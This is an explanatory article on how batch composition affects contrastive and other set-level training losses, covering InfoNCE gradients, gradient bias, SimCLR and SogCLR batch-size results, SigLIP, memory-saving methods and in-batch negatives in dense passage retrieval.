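# How batch composition shapes what models learn from in-batch and set-level training objectives

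## When an example's training target depends on the rest of its batch

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the training data. Computing the loss over the whole dataset before every adjustment would be too slow, so training software uses a small set of examples for each update, called a batch, usually drawn at random. It computes the gradient of the batch's loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change) and moves the weights a short step in the opposite direction.

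With many losses, each example contributes the same gradient regardless of which other examples are in the batch. Other losses compare each example with others in the batch. For instance, a loss may train the model to match an image to its own caption more closely than to the captions of the other images in the batch, so what the model learns from that image depends on which others are included.

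Some training targets depend on a unit smaller than the full batch. When many devices share the work, each processes a microbatch, which is part of the global batch. Some losses compare examples only within a microbatch. Reinforcement learning for language models uses groups, each containing several responses that a model samples for the same prompt. The scores in a group together determine each response's advantage, which is how much better it did than a baseline.

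### Separable and batch-dependent objectives

If a classifier gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a cat, the cross-entropy loss for that picture is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. No other picture enters the calculation. The loss for the whole dataset is a sum of such terms, one per example, which makes it a separable objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

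In a batch-dependent objective, an example's loss term depends on the other examples in its batch, microbatch or group, as well as on the weights and its own label. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) marks the difference with a subscript, writing $l(x, w)$ for the ordinary loss on an example $x$ with weights $w$, and $l_{\mathcal{B}}(x, w)$ for a loss that also depends on the batch $\mathcal{B}$. The paper needs the subscript even for image classification, because batch normalization rescales a network's internal values using statistics of the batch.

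A more general notation comes from Li and Wu (2026), in *A Stochastic Gradient Algorithm for Non-Separable Optimization with Convergence Guarantee*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = F\big(Y_1(\theta),\, Y_2(\theta),\, \dots,\, Y_N(\theta)\big)$$

The model produces an output $Y_i$ for each example i separately, and a coupling operator F takes all N outputs and returns the loss. F might sort the outputs, compute a correlation across them, or compare every pair of outputs. If F only sums one term per output, the objective is separable.

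### Why a random batch can give a biased gradient

Suppose training draws b examples at random from N, so each example has probability p = b/N of being in the batch. Under a separable objective, the summed batch gradient, averaged over all possible batches, equals p times the gradient on the full dataset. Apart from this constant factor, which the learning rate can absorb, each batch gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the full gradient.

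This argument fails for a coupling operator. Ordinary training code applies F only to the b outputs in the batch, not to all N. Li and Wu point out that this changes the function itself, which is a different problem from noise. Relations to examples outside the batch are lost, and dataset statistics become skewed when they are computed from only a few examples. If 200 examples are split at random into batches of 16, with 8 left over, one pass through the data covers every example but only about 7% of the pairs share a batch. Li and Wu define the bias as the average batch gradient minus p times the full gradient. The bias is zero for a separable objective and generally nonzero for a coupled one, though it can vanish in special cases, for instance when no change in the weights would move the outputs in the affected direction.

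In *B2P-Corr*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) show that larger batches reduce gradient bias, but slowly, for losses that reward correlation between predictions and labels. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations, and naive training estimates all three from the batch. The average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages, so the gradient is biased. This bias shrinks in proportion to 1/B, where B is the batch size, so doubling the batch roughly halves it. The same derivation shows that the gradient of the full-data correlation splits into one term per example if a few dataset-wide means, variances and covariances are known. Yan and colleagues keep running estimates of these and treat them as constants, which makes the loss separable across examples.

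Whether the bias counts as an error depends on the intended objective. Goyal and colleagues observe that if a whole batch of n examples counts as a single sample, the samples are independent again. The gradient is then unbiased for a different objective, the loss averaged over all possible batches of size n. That objective depends on n, so changing the batch size changes the function being minimized.

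### InfoNCE

The most common batch-dependent loss in this field is InfoNCE, which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It trains models that turn each input into an embedding, a vector meant to lie close to the vectors of related inputs. Closeness usually means cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which ranges from −1 to 1.

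Each training example pairs an anchor, such as an image, with a positive, such as the image's caption or a second crop of the same picture. The anchor also needs negatives, which are items it should not resemble. *Does Negative Sampling Matter?* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of how researchers choose negatives, describes how contrastive learning uses the other examples in the batch, which avoids a separate search. A batch of B pairs then gives each anchor B − 1 in-batch negatives.

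Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between anchor i and the positive of example j. The loss for anchor i is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

This is a cross-entropy loss in which the "classes" are the items in the current batch and the right answer is the anchor's own partner. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. Let $P_{ij}$ be item j's share of the denominator. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, give the gradients:

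$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{P_{ij}}{\tau} \;\; (j \neq i), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_{ii}} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j \neq i} P_{ij}$$

Training lowers each negative's similarity to the anchor in proportion to $P_{ij}$, so the negatives most similar to the anchor get most of the push. The pull on the positive equals the sum of the pushes on the negatives, so an anchor whose negatives are all dissimilar gets almost no pull toward its positive, even if that pair's similarity could still be much higher.

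*Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) writes out the same thing in terms of vectors, which makes the word "target" fairly literal. The update moves the anchor's embedding in the direction of the positive's embedding minus a weighted average of every candidate embedding in the batch, and that average changes with the batch. The example's positive is also a negative for the other anchors, so the example affects their updates too.

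### One anchor in two batches

Suppose τ = 0.1 and an anchor has similarity 0.8 to its positive and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.0 to the three negatives in its batch. The positive contributes $e^{8}$, about 2,981, to the denominator, and the negatives add about 11 in total, so the loss is about 0.004. If an item at similarity 0.7 replaces the first negative, it contributes $e^{7}$, about 1,097, and the loss rises to about 0.32, even though the pair and the weights are unchanged.

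| Item | Gradient in the first batch | Gradient in the second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (0.8) | −0.037 | −2.70 |
| First negative (0.1, then 0.7) | 0.009 | 2.68 |
| Second negative (0.2) | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| Third negative (0.0) | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The pull on the positive grows 73-fold. The new negative receives 99% of the push, and the two remaining negatives receive slightly less than before. If the new one is a hard negative, a wrong match that the model scores as very similar to the anchor, the strong push is useful because it gives the model a strong signal where it is close to a mistake. If it is a false negative, such as a second caption that describes the same picture well, the loss pushes just as hard to separate two things that belong together, because the formula uses the similarity of 0.7 regardless of what caused it.

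The temperature τ controls how much swapping a negative changes the loss. At τ = 1, the same swap moves the loss only from 0.91 to 1.07. Wang and Liu also tested both extremes. As τ approaches zero, only the nearest negative counts, and a model trained with this limiting loss learned nothing useful. As τ grows without bound, the loss pushes all negatives away equally. Models trained with that limit did much worse on downstream tasks than those trained with ordinary InfoNCE, unless training also selected hard negatives explicitly.

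The two batches also illustrate the bias. If they occurred equally often in training, the average pull on the positive would be 1.37, whereas averaging their denominators first would give a pull of 1.58. *Provable Stochastic Optimization for Global Contrastive Learning* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traces the bias to the gradient's division by the batch's sum over negatives. That sum, suitably scaled, is an unbiased estimate of the sum over the full dataset, but dividing by it makes the gradient biased. For SimCLR, a contrastive method for images, the paper's bound on the remaining error is of order $1/\sqrt{B}$ even after unlimited training, with error measured by the size of the full-data gradient.

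### Four effects that experiments often mix

When someone reports that "the batch" changed a result, the cause may be the batch's size, which examples were in it, the overall contents of the dataset, or the number of weight updates during training.

Batch size matters partly because a larger batch dilutes the effect of each hard negative. In *Concrete Jungle* (2026), a study of models that match images with text, the gradient toward a hard negative, relative to the total pull on the positive, was above 0.32 with 256 examples in the batch and fell below 0.20 with 1,024. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) proves that the gradient of the InfoNCE denominator's logarithm is a weighted average over pairs, so its upper limit does not grow with the number of negatives. Reducing the batch from 1,024 to 256 in the *Concrete Jungle* experiments nevertheless lowered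 general visual performance by 2.16% and compositional understanding by 1.18%, both in relative terms, so the easy negatives are evidently useful too.

The batch held four items both times in the worked example, so the effect came from its composition, not its size. A study that varies only the batch size and draws its batches at random does not test the effect of composition.

The dataset's own make-up would matter even if a batch could hold everything. As the number of negatives grows, the normalized loss settles toward a fixed limit, as *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, and the limit still depends on what the negatives are drawn from. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning*, state which score is best for anchor x and item y in that full-data setting:

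$$s(x, y) = \tau \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} + a(x)$$

Here $p(y)$ is how common the item is in the whole dataset, and $a(x)$ is any quantity that depends only on the anchor. Suppose two captions are equally likely for a given image, but one is a hundred times as common across the dataset. The common caption's best score is then lower by τ log 100, and reshuffling the batches does not remove this gap. At τ = 0.1 the gap is 0.46, which is large on a scale from −1 to 1.

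Batch size also changes the number of updates. With a fixed number of passes through the data, a batch k times as large means k times fewer updates, and this affects separable losses as much as any other. Goyal and colleagues compensated by multiplying the learning rate by k, raising it gradually at the start of training. Their image classifier kept its accuracy as the batch grew from 256 to 8,192 images.

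Gao and colleagues come close to separating two effects of batch size, more examples per update and more negatives per question, in a system that retrieves text passages to answer questions. They scored it by how often the top 20 passages included a correct one. With batches of 8, the score was 71.9%. They then added up the gradients of 16 such batches before each update, so each update used 128 examples but each question was still compared only with the passages in its own batch of 8. This raised the score to 77.2%. Comparing all 128 with one another raised it to 79.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from using more examples per update, and about two points came from having more negatives. The two-point figure is approximate because the run that scored 79.3% also beat the published result for the same set-up by 0.9 points, which they attributed to randomness.

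### Replacing the batch-mates

To test whether a loss is batch-dependent, one can freeze the weights and compute the gradient of a single example's loss term in two batches of the same size, changing only the other examples. Anything random about how the model processes the chosen example, such as the crop of an image, must also stay fixed. A separable loss gives the same gradient in both batches, up to rounding. With InfoNCE, the gradient changes, and the difference in length and direction measures how much the other examples mattered.

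The test has to look at the gradient before the weights are updated, because a test that measured an example's influence after the update would find batch dependence in every case. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the influence assigned to an example depends on the rest of the batch even with an ordinary per-example loss, since all the gradients go into one shared step.

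One can also run the test in reverse, adding an example and measuring how the others change. This matters in differential privacy, which aims to limit how much any one record can alter the trained model. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*, compare the two kinds of loss after capping each example's gradient at length C. Under a separable loss, an added record changes the summed gradient by at most C. Under InfoNCE, it adds its own gradient and can also change all B existing ones, which raises the bound to (2B + 1)C, or 513C for a batch of 256. This is a worst-case bound, so it gives little information about the effect of a typical record.

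Li and Wu ran a version of the test over a whole pass through the data. With the weights frozen, they summed the gradients from all the batches and compared the total with the true full-data gradient. For an objective that fits the table of inner products among 200 outputs to a target table, the cosine between the two ranged from −0.05 to 0.42 over five runs, so their directions were weakly related at best. For a second objective, which combined forces between pairs of examples with a fixed force on each example, the cosine was about 0.97. Even so, training on the batch gradients stalled about 0.14 above the minimum, while training on rows of the full-data gradient came within about 0.00002 of it. The two kinds of force cancel at the true minimum when all the data is used, but not within a batch, which keeps the whole fixed force on its members and loses most of the pairs. Multiplying the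 batch gradient by a constant to make up for the missing pairs scales both forces equally, and a run that did this stalled almost as far above the minimum.

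## Batch size in contrastive training on images and captions

Experiments with SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabeled images, show how batch size affects training with InfoNCE. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) trained SimCLR with batches of 256 to 8,192 images and for several training durations.

SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image in the batch by cropping at random, distorting the colors and blurring. A ResNet-50, a common image network, turns each copy into a list of features, and a small network called the projection head maps the features to an embedding of 128 numbers. The two copies of an image are each other's positives, and the copies of other images are negatives. In a batch of B images, each copy therefore has 2(B − 1) negatives, which is 510 for a batch of 256 and 16,382 for a batch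 of 8,192.

After training, Chen and colleagues discarded the projection head, froze the ResNet and trained a linear classifier on its features using labels from ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the percentage of test images the classifier labeled correctly. An epoch is one pass through the data. "Linear" and "square root" are two rules for raising the learning rate with the batch size.

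| Batch size | 100 epochs, linear | 100 epochs, square root | 800 epochs, linear | 800 epochs, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 57.5 | 62.8 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| 512 | 60.7 | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.4 |
| 1,024 | 62.8 | 64.3 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| 2,048 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| 4,096 | 64.6 | 64.5 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| 8,192 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 69.0 | 69.1 |

In their main text, which uses the linear rule, Chen and colleagues write that the gaps between batch sizes "decrease or disappear" with longer training. Under that rule, the gap between the smallest and largest batches falls from 7.3 points to 2.4. But the linear and square-root rules give the same learning rate only at a batch size of 4,096. At 256, the linear rule gives 0.3, a quarter of the square-root rule's 1.2. Under the square-root rule, the gap is 2.0 points after 100 epochs and 2.6 or 2.7 after 200, 400 and 800. Most of the early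 gap under the linear rule therefore came from a learning rate that was too low for the small batch, and the rest did not shrink with training. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few tenths of a point among the larger batches mean little.

### Why a larger batch helps

In the square-root columns, small batches do not appear to catch up with large ones given more training, as they would if large batches only made training faster. The linear columns show some sign of catching up. The small batch also had plenty of updates, since 800 epochs take about 4 million at a batch size of 256 and 125,000 at 8,192.

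Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit of larger batches to the extra negatives. Even easy negatives matter in large numbers, because InfoNCE's pull on the anchor toward its positive is only as strong as its total push away from the negatives. For an anchor with similarity 0.8 to its positive and 0 to every negative, at τ = 0.1, the pull is 15% of its maximum with 510 negatives and 85% with 16,382. A larger batch is also more likely to contain a hard negative, as *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) points out.

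Evidence from other fields suggests that the number of negatives only partly explains why larger batches help. In the text-retrieval test by Gao and colleagues, most of the gain came from using more examples per update, with or without more negatives. *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2024) cites work in which as few as two negatives per anchor gave better results, and concludes that the benefit comes from the batch size itself. It also notes that wav2vec 2.0, a speech model, takes its negatives only from the same recording as the anchor, so a larger batch changes neither their number nor their difficulty.

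Another account of why batch size matters uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one view of an image reduces uncertainty about the other. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) describes how InfoNCE yields a lower bound on this quantity that approaches the true value as the batch grows. With B candidates, the bound cannot exceed log B, which is 5.5 nats for 256 candidates and 9.0 nats for 8,192. The paper argues that small batches fail because of this ceiling, and it proposes a modified loss, FlatNCE, to avoid it.

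If the ceiling were the main problem, FlatNCE should close the gap. Yuan and colleagues tested it with batches of 256 on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. It beat SimCLR by 1.8 points after 100 epochs, but by only 0.4 after 800. SimCLR's own results also show that a model can do better at the contrastive task yet learn less useful features. When Chen and colleagues varied the temperature and dropped the normalization of the embeddings, the model that picked out the right partner most often, 92.1% of the time, had the worst features, with 57.0% accuracy on ImageNet. The best features (64.4%) came from a model that found the right partner 87.8% of the time. Larger batches may well come with a tighter bound, but these results give little reason to think that the tighter bound causes the improvement.

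### Gradient bias and SogCLR

The remaining explanation is that dividing by a sum over the batch biases the gradient estimate. Changyou Chen and colleagues argued this in *Why Do We Need Large Batchsizes in Contrastive Learning?* (2022). According to the summary in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), the 2022 paper shows that the estimated gradient departs further from the true one as the batch shrinks.

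Yuan and colleagues built a method, SogCLR, to remove the bias without enlarging the batch. It stores one number $u_i$ for each training image, an estimate of the average of $e^{s/\tau}$ over all of that image's negatives in the dataset. Each time the image comes up, SogCLR blends in the average from the current batch:

$$u_i \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,u_i + \gamma \cdot \text{(average over the current batch)}$$

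The gradient then uses this running value as its denominator instead of the batch's own sum. The stored values for all of ImageNet take about 5 megabytes.

After 800 epochs of training, SogCLR reached 67.9%, 69.4% and 69.6% at batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512, compared with 64.5%, 66.5% and 67.4% for SimCLR. SogCLR's 69.4% at a batch size of 256 slightly exceeds SimCLR's 69.1% at 8,192, so a model evidently does not need thousands of negatives in every update to learn features this good.

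The way the results vary with γ makes it less certain that this confirms the bias account. Accuracy is highest at γ = 0.7, at 69.4%. At γ = 0.99, one batch's average makes up 99% of the running value, which therefore smooths out almost none of the noise, yet accuracy is still 69.2%. Accuracy drops to 66.5% only at γ = 1, and all four entries for that setting match SimCLR's published results to the decimal, which suggests that they are SimCLR's own figures.

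SogCLR, unlike SimCLR, also leaves the positive out of the denominator. This keeps the pull on the positive from fading once it outscores the negatives, which happens early in SimCLR when there are few negatives. This change alone could help small batches a good deal, but the published comparison has no run that separates its effect from that of the averaging.

The gradient is also biased only relative to the full-data loss. Training minimizes the expected batch loss, for which the gradient is unbiased. *Bridging Mini-Batch and Asymptotic Analysis in Contrastive Learning* (2024) shows that for InfoNCE this expected loss changes with batch size, even after subtracting a suitable constant. The bias therefore matters only if the expected batch loss and the full-data loss have different minima.

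### The minimum when every batch gets a turn

In *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss*, Cho, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023) simplified the problem by leaving out the network and optimizing the embeddings directly, as unit vectors in d dimensions. For N examples, with N at most d + 1, the full-data loss is lowest when the two embeddings of each positive pair coincide and the embeddings of any two different examples have similarity −1/(N − 1). The examples are then equally spaced and as far apart as possible. They form an equilateral triangle when N = 3 and a regular tetrahedron when N = 4.

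Cho and colleagues then considered the loss averaged over every possible batch of size B. This average is not a constant multiple of the full-data loss, but they proved that the two have the same minimum for any B of at least 2. Randomly reshuffling the data during training makes every possible batch equally likely, so the expected loss is this average. In this setting, the bias relative to the full-data gradient therefore does not move the minimum, although it can change the path training takes to get there.

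A second theorem covers training on only some of the possible batches. With batches of two, leaving out even one pair moves the minimum away from the full-data solution. With batches of three or more, training doesn't always need every possible batch, although the paper's summary says it does. The convexity argument behind the first theorem works for any schedule in which every two examples share a batch equally often. For instance, seven examples can be arranged in seven triples so that each pair shares a batch exactly once, and those seven batches have the same minimum as all 35 possible triples.

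The theorems apply only to small datasets. SimCLR's embeddings have 128 dimensions, so the condition on N would allow at most 129 images. Cho and colleagues proved a similar result for N = 2d under extra symmetry assumptions, but left the other cases with more than d + 1 examples open. When the vectors cannot all be equally far apart, different batch sizes may lead to different arrangements. A real network also cannot place each embedding independently of the rest.

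### Four examples in fixed batches of two

Lee and colleagues analyzed training with batches that never change. If examples 1 and 2 are always in one batch and examples 3 and 4 in the other, each batch's loss is lowest when its two examples have embeddings pointing in opposite directions, with similarity −1. Minimizing the loss over all four examples in a single batch would instead give each of the six pairs a similarity of −1/3.

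Training on the fixed batches doesn't constrain how examples 1 and 2 lie relative to 3 and 4. The embeddings of the two batches might lie along perpendicular axes or along the same axis, in which case examples 1 and 3 could have exactly the same embedding. The table compares these arrangements with the tetrahedron, using the InfoNCE loss per anchor at τ = 1 and assuming that positive pairs coincide.

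| Arrangement | Similarity of batch-mates | Similarity of other pairs | Loss, two fixed batches | Loss, all six batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Perpendicular axes | −1 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.251 |
| One shared axis | −1 | half 1, half −1 | 0.127 | 0.316 |

With fixed batches, the last two arrangements both have a lower loss than the tetrahedron. Their losses are equal, even though the last one maps different examples to the same point. When all six pairs are used as batches, the tetrahedron has the lowest loss, as Cho and colleagues' theorem implies.

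For n examples in fixed batches of m, Lee and colleagues proved that the average similarity of negative pairs is −1/(n − 1), the same as with a full batch. The similarities are no longer equal, however. Their variance lies between

$$\frac{n-m}{(m-1)(n-1)^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{n(n-m)}{(m-1)(n-1)^2}$$

For the four examples, this gives a limit of 2/9 for perpendicular axes and 8/9 for the shared axis. Both limits shrink as m grows and reach zero when the batch contains every example.

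Ordinary training reshuffles the batches, so the theorem describes an extreme case. Lee and colleagues tested whether a weaker version of the effect appears with random batches by training SimCLR with a small ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories. The variance of the negative-pair similarities was 0.165 with batches of 32 and fell steadily to 0.140 with batches of 512. The direction fits the theory, but a 16-fold increase in batch size removed only 15% of the variance. Much of the remaining variance presumably comes from the data, since some photographs look more alike than others.

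To reduce the variance directly, they add a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left(s_{ij} + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)^2$$

The penalty pushes every negative pair's similarity toward the full-batch value, which is close to zero for a large dataset. With λ = 30, the variance of these similarities at a batch size of 32 fell to 0.101, well below the variance at a batch size of 512 without the penalty. So the penalty must remove more than the variance that small batches add, and Lee and colleagues warn that it can suppress real differences in similarity between images.

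The penalty's gains in accuracy were mostly modest. On CIFAR it helped SimCLR and two related losses, more so at small batch sizes. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, the effect depended on the temperature. Accuracy rose from 68.6% to 72.9% at τ = 0.5 but fell from 70.1% to 69.5% at τ = 0.1. With each method at its best temperature, the penalty raised accuracy from 73.8% to 74.0%. On the full ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 51.8% to 52.5% after 100 epochs. The penalty's clearest practical benefit is that the temperature needs less careful tuning.

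### CLIP and the sigmoid loss

CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, uses InfoNCE in both directions. The model must pick out each image's caption from all the captions in the batch, and each caption's image from all the images. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs with a batch size of 32,768, as Yuan and colleagues note. Even at that size, one pass through the data compares each image with only about 0.008% of the other captions.

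Yuan and colleagues tried their running averages on a small imitation of CLIP, using the 100-category subset of ImageNet and giving each photograph a caption of the form "This is a photo of [CLASS]". With batches of 128, ordinary InfoNCE scored 67.7% after 30 epochs and dropped to 63.4% after 60, while SogCLR rose from 69.5% to 71.3%. These results may be weak evidence about CLIP itself. With only 100 distinct captions for 128 images, every batch contains repeats, which act as false negatives, whereas real captions repeat far less often.

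SigLIP, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the choice among candidates with a yes-or-no question about each pair: do this image and this caption belong together? In the notation of Lee and colleagues, with B pairs in the batch, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} \log\left(1 + e^{-t s_{ii} + b}\right) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \neq j} \log\left(1 + e^{\,t s_{ij} - b}\right)$$

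The first sum covers the true pairs and the second covers the mismatched ones. The ratio b/t is the similarity at which the predicted probability of a match is 0.5, and t sets how sharply that probability changes around that point.

The sigmoid loss has no denominator shared across pairs, so for a fixed batch size, the gradient with respect to a pair's similarity depends only on that similarity. In the earlier worked example, replacing a negative at similarity 0.1 with one at 0.7 made InfoNCE's pull on the positive 73 times as strong. With the sigmoid loss at t = 10 and b = 10, and leaving out the common factor 1/B, the pull on the positive is 8.81 in both batches. The push on the replaced negative rises from 0.001 to 0.47, and the pushes on the other two negatives don't change.

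The batch still determines which mismatched pairs appear in the loss. An anchor's embedding moves according to the sum of its pushes and pulls, which depends on the other examples in the batch. False negatives are still pushed away, and the loss never directly pushes apart two examples that never share a batch. Lee and colleagues' theorem on fixed batches also covers the sigmoid loss, so when the four examples are trained in fixed batches of two, the examples in each batch again end up with a cosine similarity of −1.

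Batch size also affects the balance between the two sums. A batch has B true pairs and B(B − 1) mismatched ones, so doubling B roughly doubles the weight of the negatives relative to the positives. Li and Wu found the same imbalance between forces on single examples and forces between pairs. Multiplying the second sum by (N − 1)/(B − 1) corrects it exactly, making the batch gradient an unbiased estimate of the gradient for all N examples. InfoNCE has no such correction because it combines the pairs in its denominator before taking the logarithm.

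Lee and colleagues show that when b is too small for the number of examples being compared, negatives weigh too much in the loss. The loss is then lowest with negatives' similarities pushed below −1/(n − 1) and positives no longer fully aligned. By their condition, this happens above about 22,000 examples when t = 10 and b = 10. The exact figure should not be applied to real models, because the result assumes an embedding with at least as many dimensions as examples. Still, the result shows that values of t and b chosen for one batch size may not suit another. Their preferred remedy is to add image–image and caption–caption pairs as further negatives.

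### Fitting a larger batch into memory

Most training memory holds the network's intermediate results, which are needed to compute gradients. Summing gradients over several microbatches, as in the text-retrieval test, saves memory but does not give each anchor more negatives.

Gradient caching, the method of Gao and colleagues, reduces the memory needed for a large batch by processing it in microbatches, in two passes. In the first pass, the network processes each microbatch and keeps only the embeddings, which are small. The loss is then computed over all the embeddings together, along with its gradient for each embedding. In the second pass, the network processes each microbatch again, this time keeping the intermediate results, and backpropagates the stored embedding gradients to the weights. By the chain rule, the sum of the microbatch gradients equals the gradient for the full batch.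 The method requires one extra forward pass. The network must also treat each example separately, and both passes must use the same random choices, such as crops.

Storing the table of similarities becomes a problem in large batches because its size grows with the square of the batch size. For CLIP's batch, the table has about 1.1 billion entries, or 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. For a million examples, it would take about 4 terabytes. But InfoNCE's denominators are sums, so software can compute them block by block without storing the whole table. This is simpler with the sigmoid loss, because each block's contribution can be computed independently.

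Other methods supply more negatives without a larger batch. MoCo keeps a queue of embeddings from recent batches and uses them as negatives, replacing the oldest as new ones arrive. A slowly changing copy of the network produces these embeddings, so old and new ones remain comparable. MoCo's second version, which adopted SimCLR's projection head and strong image distortions, reached 71.1% on ImageNet with batches of 256, according to Yuan and colleagues. That is two points above the best figure in the SimCLR table.

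One can also make the loss rely less on negatives. One function of negatives is to prevent collapse, in which the network gives every image the same embedding. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) adds terms to the loss that prevent collapse with as few as two examples in the batch. When the batch shrank from 512 to 128, accuracy fell more steeply for a model trained with the contrastive loss alone than for one with these terms and a prediction loss. The anti-collapse terms need no negative pairs, but they still depend on the batch because they use its statistics.

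### Where the gains stop

Chen and colleagues also trained SimCLR with batches of up to about 32,000 images and for up to 3,200 epochs. Accuracy leveled off at a batch size of about 8,192, but longer training continued to help. *Breaking the Memory Barrier* (2024), a study of memory-saving contrastive training, found that performance can fall at a batch size of around a million.

The paper kept the learning rate fixed across batch sizes and notes that large batches need more epochs to get enough updates. It does not attribute the decline to the negatives. For a dataset of CLIP's size, one epoch means about 12,200 updates at a batch size of 32,768 and about 400 at a batch size of one million. The decline therefore shows that a huge batch can do worse under a fixed recipe, but not how it would do with a tuned learning rate and longer training.

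A larger batch may also help on familiar data but hurt on less familiar data. Stolarski, Czuba and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Data Augmentation via Contrastive Generator Inversion (DCBA)*, trained a CLIP-like model to match graphs with the settings that generated them. Raising the batch size to 64 improved the model's score for recovering those settings, where 1 is perfect, from 0.751 to 0.761 on ordinary test cases, but lowered it from 0.527 to 0.491 on cases at the edge of the training range. This is one small-scale comparison, and the differences are slight.

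*Concrete Jungle* reports that hard negatives make up a smaller share of the gradient as the batch grows. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs and gave every pair its own artificial hard negative, made by changing one important word in the caption and generating an image to match. Each anchor therefore had exactly one such negative at any batch size, while the number of easy ones kept growing. The result is compatible with the idea that larger batches supply more hard negatives, because in a randomly drawn batch, naturally occurring hard negatives would increase along with the easy ones.

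Because the smaller batch did worse overall, the researchers kept the batch at 1,024 and changed the weighting. They added a margin m to the hard negative's score inside the softmax, which multiplies its term in the denominator by $e^m$. The largest margin allowed, 2, would raise a hard negative's share of the total push from 20% to about 65%. The margin varies with how concrete the changed word is, since replacing a word like "mug" alters the image more visibly than replacing an abstract one. When the altered image is hard to tell from the original, the margin is negative, which reduces that pair's weight in the loss.

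## In-batch negatives in text retrieval

A search system that matches on meaning stores an embedding of every passage and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Training such a system requires pairs of a question and a passage that answers it, along with many passages that do not, called negatives. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) took most of the negatives from the batch, which is now common practice.

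Their system, DPR, uses two copies of the language model BERT, one for questions and one for passages. Each turns its input into a vector of 768 numbers, and a pair's score is the dot product of its two vectors. For a batch of B pairs, one matrix multiplication gives all B × B scores. The loss is InfoNCE with τ = 1 and dot products in place of cosine similarities.

Karpukhin and colleagues compared several sources of negatives on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the top 5, 20 or 100 retrieved passages included the answer. BM25 is a standard keyword-matching method, and the BM25 negatives are passages it ranks highly that do not contain the answer.

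| Negatives for each question | From the same batch | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 random passages | no | 47.0 | 64.3 | 77.8 |
| 7 passages that answer other questions | no | 42.6 | 63.1 | 78.3 |
| 7 passages that answer other questions | yes | 51.1 | 69.1 | 80.8 |
| 31 passages that answer other questions | yes | 52.1 | 70.8 | 82.1 |
| 127 passages that answer other questions | yes | 55.8 | 73.0 | 83.1 |
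| The same 31, plus 32 from BM25 | yes | 65.0 | 77.3 | 84.4 |
| The same 127, plus 128 from BM25 | yes | 65.8 | 78.0 | 84.9 |

Increasing the number of in-batch negatives from 31 to 127 raised top-20 accuracy by 2.2 points. Adding one BM25 passage per question to the original 31 negatives raised it by 6.5 points, so the difficulty of the negatives mattered more than their number. Adding a second BM25 passage per question did not improve accuracy further.

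The step from the second row to the third is harder to explain. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that reusing the batch creates more training pairs, but each question has seven negatives in both rows. One remaining difference is that, within a batch, the same update raises each passage's similarity to its own question and lowers its similarity to the other questions.

The finished system found an answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of test questions, against 59.1% for BM25. It trained on at most 255 negatives at a time, but in use it had to search 21 million passages. *RocketQA* (2020) identifies this mismatch between training and use as a main obstacle. Its cross-batch negatives narrow the gap a little by drawing each question's negatives from the global batch, across all devices, rather than only from one microbatch.

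### Popular passages

Only passages that answer some training question can serve as in-batch negatives. DPR had 58,880 training questions from Natural Questions, so at most 0.28% of the passages in its collection could be in-batch negatives. If passage j is the positive in a share $q_j$ of the training pairs, it appears as a negative for each question about $(B-1)\,q_j$ times in a batch of $B$ pairs. A passage that answers 100 training questions is therefore pushed away about 100 times as often as one that answers a single question.

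Training also pulls it toward its own questions 100 times as often, but not toward any others. The net effect is the penalty on common items already seen in the best InfoNCE score, which depends on the ratio $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$.

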